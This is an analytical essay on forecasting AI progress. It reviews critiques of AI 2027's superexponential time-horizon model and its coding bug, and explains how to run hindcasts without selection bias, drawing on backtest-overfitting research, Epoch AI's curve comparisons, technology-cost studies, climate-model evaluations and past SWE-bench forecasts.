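The appendix gave several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against superexponential growth, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was the faster pace of progress since 2024, which both sides now consider weak evidence for superexponential growth.

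The main remaining argument comes from the definition of a time horizon. As Kwa and colleagues pointed out, an AI that could do every task experts can would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The appendix expressed uncertainty about whether a superintelligent AI would have an infinite horizon, but by December AI Futures Project thought this more likely than not.

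Lifland also argues that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. In his view, to get from one-minute to two-minute tasks, an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge, and there are many separate things to know. To get from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, it mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes.

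titotal doubts this even for people, since an amateur with tutorials might manage a one-week job, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. AI might find long tasks harder still, because it learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks. In a later exchange titotal pointed out that the median curve goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. That is hardly long enough to train a new model, and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

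The argument from the definition is persuasive about where the curve ends, but it barely constrains when the bend begins. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months each until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, and only then does each doubling start to take 10% less time than the last. The 10-year threshold would then arrive after five years instead of three. Lifland's May 2025 update allowed for late bends like this one and treated the 10% as uncertain.

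### Two curves through the same eleven points

To see whether the data could settle the matter, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements. The first was the superexponential formula, with its three numbers chosen by the fitting program: a start of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% each time. The second, which titotal calls "quadexp", also has three:

$$H = H_0 \times 2^{\,A t^2 + B t}$$

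Here *t* is in years, *H*₀ is again 9.5 minutes, *A* is 0.1 and *B* is 2.17. The horizon doubles 2.17 times a year at first, and that rate rises by 0.2 every year, so progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

The two curves fit the measurements equally well, and both fit better than the curves AI 2027 used. The first predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months. Eleven data points are too few to distinguish them, yet the full AI 2027 model had about nine parameters. METR had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

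titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to trust. The dates are for 80% horizons.

| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
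| Constant doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two curves already look far too fast. They predicted a 1.5-month horizon by mid-2026, but the longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Ranking such curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them would be fairer, but that requires more data points than anyone had in 2025.

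AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the apparent bend in the past data is weak evidence for a superexponential trend. Their case therefore depends on the conceptual arguments, and a reader who doesn't accept those has no reason to give this curve a 40% probability.

### Running the model backwards

Even the runs with a constant doubling time weren't really exponential, because the model assumed in all of them that AI would speed up AI research. It did this with a multiplier, where 1 means research at the speed it would have without any help from AI. The multiplier was about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's version, 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. In between, the code used the formula

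$$m = m_0 \left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{q}$$

where *m*₀ is the multiplier at the start, *m*<sub>f</sub> is the multiplier at the end and *q* is the share of the progress already made. The model averaged the result with a 1, to represent computing power, which it assumed AI wouldn't affect.

titotal ran the simulation backwards by making the time steps negative. For 2022 it gave an overall research speed of about 0.6. That can't be right, because help from AI can't make research slower than no help at all in a model where AI only helps. It also contradicted Jurkovic, who had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would be without them. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022.

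Some people thought this test unfair. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the superexponential curves describe something expected only in the future, so nobody should expect them to match the past unless the modellers designed them to. An AI agent may be almost useless to researchers until it crosses some threshold of reliability and then quickly become very useful. AI Futures Project also warned against relying too much on backward runs, because METR's data are few and noisy and the earliest models' scores come from a different set of very short tasks. titotal had answered in advance that 2025 isn't a special year, and that someone who started the same simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds.

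Mowshowitz's objection is reasonable for the horizon curve, since a change that begins in 2025 can't show up in data from 2021. But it doesn't resolve the problem with the multiplier, which was below 1 even though its definition ruled that out.

The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1:

$$m = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_f - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{q}$$

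A test that many readers considered unfair revealed an error in the forecast. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published code made research about 3.1 times as fast, while the intended formula makes it 1.9 times as fast. AI Futures Project found that fixing this made the median date nine months later.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched METR's past data better and the constant doubling time matched the earliest points worse. AI Futures Project admit that the good match was partly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. A rough check by hand suggests neither curve fits very well. METR put the 80% horizon of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, at two seconds. Counting back from 15 minutes in early 2025, the superexponential curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019, about a year too early, and the constant doubling time reaches it in late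 2021, more than a year too late.

### The published graph and the unused fit

AI 2027 included a graph of a steeply bending line through METR's data points, but the line didn't come from the model. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team said those two horizons were too short to be meaningful, but the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds. The line fits less well when the missing points are included.

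Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, and Kokotajlo later plotted new AI models on versions of this graph and presented them as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". AI Futures Project apologised for not using a real run of the timelines model, and reported another bug it had since found, which had made the line too steep in 2025. They argue that the mistake understated their case, because new AI models that kept up with the drawn line were ahead of the timelines model's typical run. This is true of the pace of progress but, as they also say, it is hardly evidence about the shape of the curve.

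The second method, which the forecasters preferred, had a similar problem. Its first step was to forecast when AI would match the best human score on METR's RE-Bench problems. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which required them to set a ceiling, the highest possible score. They assumed 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, the curve had already nearly levelled off. Neither result means much, because an S-shaped curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling until growth starts to slow.

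In any case, the simulation didn't use the fit. The code took each forecaster's own range of dates:

| Source of the date | 80% interval for matching the best human |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after learning that a table in the appendix did list the forecasters' dates. AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed those dates, that the appendix gave reasons for adjusting it, and that two forecasters could hardly have disagreed if both had simply used the curve. They clarified the text, and they dropped RE-Bench from their next model because, as they more or less conceded, that step had no real purpose.

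A reader without programming skills could have caught some of this, because the caption and the appendix gave different percentages and METR's chart had two more points than AI 2027's.

### Judgement as an input, and the "least bad" model

These details reflect a disagreement about what a model is for. titotal thinks that nobody should base life decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or has been checked against data, and that this one met neither condition. titotal offers no alternative forecast and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

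Lifland defends the use of judgement. There is little data so far on some of the most important influences, such as how much AI will speed up research, and a forecaster who leaves them out is implicitly guessing that they have no effect. In AI Futures Project's reply, he gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The benefits come over decades, after the cost, so the decision depends on when AI might be able to do legal work, whether or not the student puts a number on it. He thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. In his first response, in June 2025, he called the model the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let other people see his reasoning and correct it.

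One commenter answered that being the least bad isn't enough, because if the result is very sensitive to a few numbers and the forecaster picks the ones that feel right, he might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that so many adjustable numbers were a reason for distrust, but said he had tried not to tune them to his existing beliefs.

Another reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, takes a position between the two. Its author found the superexponential curve suspicious before reading the critique, and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code. But the author also argues that someone who is extremely uncertain should see a real chance of artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes, and that most people's plans ignore that chance completely.

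Mowshowitz called the critique excellent in substance, though he objected to the word "bad" in its title and to what he saw as applying the standards of physics to a social forecast. He agreed that the model had too little uncertainty, and noted that more uncertainty would allow for earlier dates as well as later ones. He also thought the 15-nanosecond result showed that something was wrong, and would have started the bend only once horizons were at least minutes long. He preferred the simpler method and would have used the second one only to inform his intuition. He thought the criticisms changed the dates and probabilities but not the basic conclusion that superhuman coders might come soon.

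AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. With all the corrections, including a few of the team's own, the median for the simpler method with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland is right that 30% is still a serious possibility. But the median moved by more than two years after outsiders read the code, so giving it as a month and a year overstated its precision.

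Judgement is a legitimate input as long as readers can tell where it was used. A fitted curve on a chart suggests that its shape came from the data, which wasn't true here. The AI Futures Project has since added a notice to the appendix saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The AI Futures Model

The team published a replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), at the end of December. It still starts from METR's time horizons, but relates them to "effective compute" instead of calendar time. An AI's effective compute is the computing power that would be needed to train an equally good AI with the methods of a fixed reference year, so it rises when companies buy more chips or find better algorithms. If either slows down, the model predicts slower AI progress.

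The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers. The third covers how fast AI then improves itself. The simulation begins in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model's superexponential version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. The bug accounts for about half of that reduction, and the model now also assumes that new ideas get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and the computing power that experiments need adds about another.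 The last year comes from updated estimates, mostly of how horizons grow. So most of the change came from better modelling of research, and very little from new data.

The new model still assumes that each doubling is easier than the last, by 8% in Lifland's median case. According to AI Futures Project, he tested that number against his intuition. Without looking at what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder it is to get from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and then compared weeks with years in the same way. The first comparison implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and the second implied about 30%. He kept a single rate for all doublings because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

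The table shows how much this number affects the original formula's results. It keeps the 15-minute start and the 4.5-month first doubling, and again leaves out any help from AI.

| Reduction per doubling | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8% | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
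| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Kokotajlo ran the same check on the new model and published the result, as every forecaster who assumes a bending curve should. The AI Futures Project reports that switching to a pure exponential and keeping his other settings delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date is 2030. Someone who rejects the superexponential curve but trusts the recent pace would therefore forecast a date only about a year later than Kokotajlo's.

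The forecast moved earlier in its first revision. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR's revised suite and new models showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change in doubling time was based on measurements and the change in the required horizon on opinion, so the update would have been easier to judge if it had shown how far each change moved the dates.

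By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on the shape of METR's curve. It wrote that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an automated coder. It added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

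In the simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. No curve goes to infinity in this calculation, but the starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months.

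All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the settings for each method, but the same three forecasters chose them all. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw what the simple uplift model predicted before he settled on his uplift numbers.

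## Running hindcasts without picking the ones that work

A good match with the past is weak evidence if the forecaster could have chosen which match to show. The match can also be partly luck, as the AI 2027 team admitted about its corrected model. A hindcast is stronger evidence when the forecaster decides how to run it before seeing any results and then publishes all of them.

### The procedure, tried on four dates

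1. Fix the forecasting method, including the rule for choosing data points.
2. Fix the error measure and how far ahead to predict.
3. Choose the first cut-off date and hide everything after it.
4. Fit the method to what is left, make the prediction and record the error.
5. Move the cut-off forward and repeat until the data run out.
6. Publish every error, next to the errors of a simple rival such as "nothing will change".

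Repeating a hindcast with the cut-off moved forward one observation at a time is called an expanding-window test. A cruder version, which moves the cut-off six months at a time, can be done by hand. For example, the rule could be that the best ECI score will rise over the next six months by half as much as it rose over the past year. Epoch AI's published scores are enough to run this test four times.

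| Cut-off | Best score | Prediction for six months later | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 130.0 | 131.9 | 142.7 | −10.8 |
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 150.9 | 147.5 | +3.4 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 156.3 | 155.1 | +1.2 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 161.3 | 162.5 | −1.2 |

The usual error measure is the root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so that large misses count heavily. Over all four runs it is 5.7 points, but a forecaster who showed only the last two could report 1.2. The plain average of the four errors, ignoring their signs, is 4.1 points, so a forecaster could also make the method look more accurate by choosing that measure.

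The rival forecast, which assumes that AI will stop improving, has a root mean square error of 8.6 points, so the rule is only about a third better over all four runs.

The bad run covers the months in which OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This run, in the first row, is probably the most useful of the four, because a forecast for 2030 also has to stay accurate through surprises like that one. A forecaster might still feel that the run was unfair, since the release couldn't have been predicted from the data.

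### Why a reader needs to know the number of attempts

Trying several methods and showing only the best has the same effect as trying several cut-off dates. If ten worthless methods each have a one-in-five chance of passing a hindcast, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If a forecaster tries ten worthless methods and each has a one in five chance of passing the test, two will pass on average. To bring the chance of any false pass down to one in five, the forecaster would need a test that a worthless method passes only 2.2% of the time. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Similar curves tend to succeed and fail together, so ten variants of one curve may count as only two or three attempts.

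Investors have the same problem with backtests, which are hindcasts of trading strategies. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of several worthless strategies will look. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. If someone tries *N* independent strategies whose true ratio is zero on *y* years of data, the best ratio will on average be no higher than

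$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{y}}$$

Within that limit, the best of ten worthless strategies will show a ratio of about 1.57 over one year, and the best of 128 will show about 2.6. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first few attempts. With five years of data, an analyst who tries 45 such strategies can expect to find one with a ratio of 1.

Bailey and colleagues also simulated 1,000 daily prices that moved at random and searched them for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of purchase day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The winner had a ratio of 1.27, and a standard significance test gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. That result was badly wrong because the test assumes a single strategy chosen in advance, and this one was the best of 8,800.

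"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" compares hiding the number of backtests tried to an old swindle. An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month the adviser writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Something similar can happen in AI forecasting without any swindler, because many people publish forecasts and readers remember the ones who were right.

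*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), from the same group, proposes a way to measure overfitting. It splits the record into two halves in many different ways, picks the best strategy on one half and checks how it ranks on the other. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks below the median. The method requires the results of every strategy tried, which forecasters rarely publish. Some splits also pick the strategy on later data and test it on earlier data, which is hard to justify for a trend.

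Finance is an extreme case, though, because share prices are mostly noise. AI scores have risen so steadily that almost any upward line will pass a crude hindcast. Selection therefore matters more when choosing between curves whose predictions differ by a few points than when judging whether AI is improving.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In 2025 titotal could not tell two very different curves apart with 11 data points. A year later there were more models to test them on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published on 16 April 2026, is the best example so far of how to choose between curves without favouring one in advance.

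Epoch used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write working code for unusual problems. It then chose the data points for each measure in four ways:

- every model that beat all earlier ones on release
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
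- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series, but with a straight line drawn between one record and the next

The last version guards against an artefact, because companies that release models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each of these sixteen datasets. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line with at most one breakpoint, added only if the data justified it under a statistical rule. The other five bent upwards by different amounts, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as the AI 2027 curve did.

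That makes 128 fits, as many as the worthless strategies it took to produce a Sharpe ratio of 2.6. If Epoch had shown only the best fit, nobody could have judged it. Instead, Epoch showed how accurately each curve predicted and checked whether the same curves kept predicting best.

Epoch fitted each curve only to the data up to a cut-off, starting with at least four or five points, and used it to predict what followed. It then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. Epoch calculated the error over five horizons, from the next data point to 12 months, but had decided beforehand that six months would be the main one. It wanted a horizon long enough to count as forecasting and short enough to leave several tests. The six-month error is an average over all predictions within six months of the cut-off, so many of them were for less than six months ahead.

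Finally, Epoch checked how much the rankings depended on particular observations. It removed one observation at a time, or one block containing a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this an approximate technique and not a formal test, which is fair, because the trials share nearly all their data.

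Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the pair of lines did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. That uncertainty matters as much to a forecaster as the speed-up, because those curves give very different forecasts for 2030.

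A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests this may be because models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't concentrated on training them for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A less careful analyst could have left WeirdML out as a weak dataset and reported that all the measures agreed.

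The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. They also include many of the same models, so one strong release can favor the same curve on all three. A result of three out of four is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

The models released after the study provide a small test whose results Epoch couldn't have known in advance. The next table compares two of Epoch's curves, refitted by hand to the record-setting models up to March 2026, with the next two records on the ECI.

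| | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Line through reasoning models only | 159.4 | 161.1 |
| One line through all records since March 2023 | 158.5 | 160.2 |
| Measured score | 161.7 | 162.5 |

The line for reasoning models came closer both times, but two new models aren't enough to show which line predicts better. Epoch's 90% intervals extend about three points either side of each score, and only one of the four predictions is outside them, by less than half a point.

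### Progress that the designers had already seen

The people who design a hindcast can already know the later data, even if the curve is fitted without them. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. An analyst can fit METR's data up to 2022 and predict 2024, but METR's researchers already knew what had happened in 2024 when they chose what to measure. If someone had tried several measures, the one that gave a smooth line would have been the most likely to become famous, even if everyone was honest.

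Bailey and colleagues point out that in investment research, any experienced analyst knows how markets behaved in the period held back for testing, and may use that knowledge in designing a strategy without realising it. They add that holding back data is a poor method for small samples. They cite a recommendation of at least 1,000 observations, and AI forecasters usually have a few dozen.

The ECI has a partial defence. Its statistical model uses no information about release dates or computing power, as Epoch AI explained in December 2025, so Epoch didn't build the steady rise over time into the formula. But the designers chose the formula and the benchmarks after most of the progress had happened.

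Later data can also leak into a hindcast through the scores themselves. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so results from 2026 can change a score for 2024. The April study has this flaw because it took its ECI scores from Epoch's archive, and the hand-worked hindcast above has it too. A forecaster in July 2024 couldn't have known that the best model's score was 130.0, because the scale didn't exist yet. Epoch has extended the index back to December 2021, but advises caution with values from before 2023.

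Knowing the outcome can also affect which curves an analyst tries. Epoch's winning pair of lines depends on separating reasoning models from the rest. In early 2024, a forecaster would have had to guess that this division, which looks obvious now, would matter. The pair of lines describes what happened well, but its success is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

Analysts can fix the mechanical leak by recalculating every score at each cut-off from the results available then. The only complete remedy for the rest is to publish the method and wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and said they would report six months later how it had done on data nobody had yet seen. By that standard, only data from March 2025 onward can provide a clean test of METR's chart.

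### How fast errors grow with distance

Six months is a reasonable distance for a test, but most people want forecasts for several years ahead. Research on technology costs, which have longer records, gives some idea of how much worse those forecasts will be.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a generalised version of Moore's law on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They estimated the constant from the five most recent yearly changes, then predicted every later year in the record. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which gave 8,212 forecasts, and analysed the 6,391 made no more than 20 years ahead.

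They also worked out beforehand how large the errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from the shocks. The second comes from getting the average pace slightly wrong, which does little harm at first but eventually dominates. With five yearly changes, typical errors grow like this:

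| Years ahead | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.1 |

The actual forecast errors grew at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model implied. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and adjusting the model for this made it fit at nearly all forecast horizons. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

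If AI progress behaved the same way, a five-year forecast made from three years of data would have nearly five times the typical error of a six-month forecast, and more if good years tend to follow one another. A curve that predicts the ECI to within two points over six months could easily be off by ten points after five years. Estimating the error this way is more useful than a pass or fail because it gives the forecaster error bars that account for past surprises.

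Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to choose their sample. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Anyone who predicted in nuclear power's early years that its cost would fall would have made a large error that isn't in their sample. They do list all 13 with their statistics, and report that leaving out different sets of technologies made little difference to the main results.

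AI forecasters face a similar temptation, since people seldom extend the trend of a benchmark on which models have stopped improving.

Modelling the cause of progress instead of extending a trend through time hardly improved forecasts of technology costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used past data to compare Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows, with Moore's law, which extends the cost trend through time. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

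### Wrong inputs and wrong models

Modelling the cause can also show why a forecast failed. A climate projection can miss because the model misrepresents the climate or because its makers guessed wrong about future emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) separated these two errors in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They judged models only on the years after publication, which modellers couldn't have tuned them to fit. They found 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 through a literature search and in the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body.

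First they compared the predicted warming with the measured warming, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with it. Then they corrected for the inputs. The relevant input is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants. They divided the warming by the change in human-caused forcing, for each projection and for the real world:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

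Here Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the change in forcing, and *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics still cite it. But the scenario assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it actually did. After correcting for that, the overestimate is roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty.

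A correction like this could easily become an excuse for failed projections, so it matters that Hausfather and colleagues applied it to the successful ones too. One projection from 1970 had predicted the warming correctly but failed after the correction. It had made the climate too sensitive and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes had cancelled out. The correction moved five projections from fail to pass and one from pass to fail, but the average skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming, stayed at 0.69.

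RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that the calculation is also limited because different pollutants warm the planet by different amounts for the same forcing, and because nobody knows the true forcing exactly.

AI forecasts have inputs too, mainly computing power. Suppose a forecaster claims that the time horizon doubles whenever computing power triples, and that computing power will triple every six months. The forecast is then four doublings in two years. If computing power tripled only every eight months and the horizon doubled three times, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, but the claimed link between computing power and the time horizon was right. A fair report would give both results, because someone who had planned around the forecast was still misled.

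Climate scientists can make this separation because modellers published their assumptions in advance and other people measured the real values. AI companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use. A forecaster who blames a miss on slow growth in computing power may be right, but outsiders will struggle to check.

### Forecasts of AI agents for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran hindcasts and also made forecasts whose dates have now passed. They compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability. This was either PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, or the model's Elo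 rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers.

They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They recalculated PC-1 at each step from the data available by then, and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict, which closes the leak in Epoch's later study. They published the errors for all six methods, with scores running from 0 to 1:

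| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method used PC-1, but the paper uses the runner-up because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. This is a good reason, and readers can see how much accuracy was lost. In both two-step methods, forecasts based on dates were also more accurate than those based on computing power, much as Moore's law had predicted about as well as Wright's law.

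In February 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks. They predicted 55% to 66% on Cybench, a set of computer security problems, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The third benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real problems from popular software projects. They made one forecast for the best agents anyone had built and another for models in a simple scaffold without special tuning. These forecasts are the easiest to score because so many people have published results on SWE-bench Verified.

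| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 87% | about 81% |
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | about 78% |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

The first outcome comes from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025 and nothing higher until Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. Some results may have been a little better. The forecast covered the best agents however they worked, but Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, for example, leaves out scores that Anthropic got by running a model many times in parallel. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. A model therefore first passed 90% about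 a month after the central forecast, well inside the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

The forecast for the simple scaffold was much worse. The closest match to that scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and a basic loop. SWE-bench uses it to compare models directly. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 24 points above the forecast. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same scaffold, at least 16 months before the forecast date for reaching 90%.

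Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and that its forecasts might be too cautious. That omission probably explains much of the second miss, since reasoning models do on their own some of what elaborate scaffolds used to do. It doesn't explain the first miss, an overly optimistic forecast that the best agents would be 33 points ahead of a simple scaffold. The real gap was about three points.

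The forecast missed by 24 points, though the chosen method's average error in the hindcasts was only 9.5. Some hindcasts covered just two months, while the real forecast covered 11. If all the hindcasts had covered two months, and errors grew only with the square root of time, as they do when shocks accumulate and the pace is known exactly, an average error of 9.5 points would grow to about 22 over 11 months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods. They could have quantified this uncertainty by widening the range around each predicted score for longer forecasts.

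## Checking claims that progress has sped up

The worst error in the ECI hindcast came when reasoning models arrived and the pace of progress changed. Forecasters therefore watch for such changes, and since April 2026 many have argued that another one is under way. This matters to a forecast because if the pace doubles, a threshold that was three years away is only eighteen months away. But a change of pace is harder to measure than the pace itself, because it is the difference between two slopes, and the more recent slope is usually estimated from few models.

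### Two lines and a breakpoint

The usual method fits one line to the models before a certain date, the breakpoint, and a line with a different slope to the models after it. If the two lines have to meet, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

Here *y* is the score, *t* is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The score rises by *b* points a year before the break and by *b* + *d* afterwards, so the slope ratio is

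$$r = \frac{b + d}{b}$$

An analyst can also let the new line start higher than the old one ended, which allows for a one-off jump. At 15 points a year, a jump of six points brings every later milestone forward by about five months. But a slope ratio of 2 halves the wait for every milestone, which could bring a distant one forward by years.

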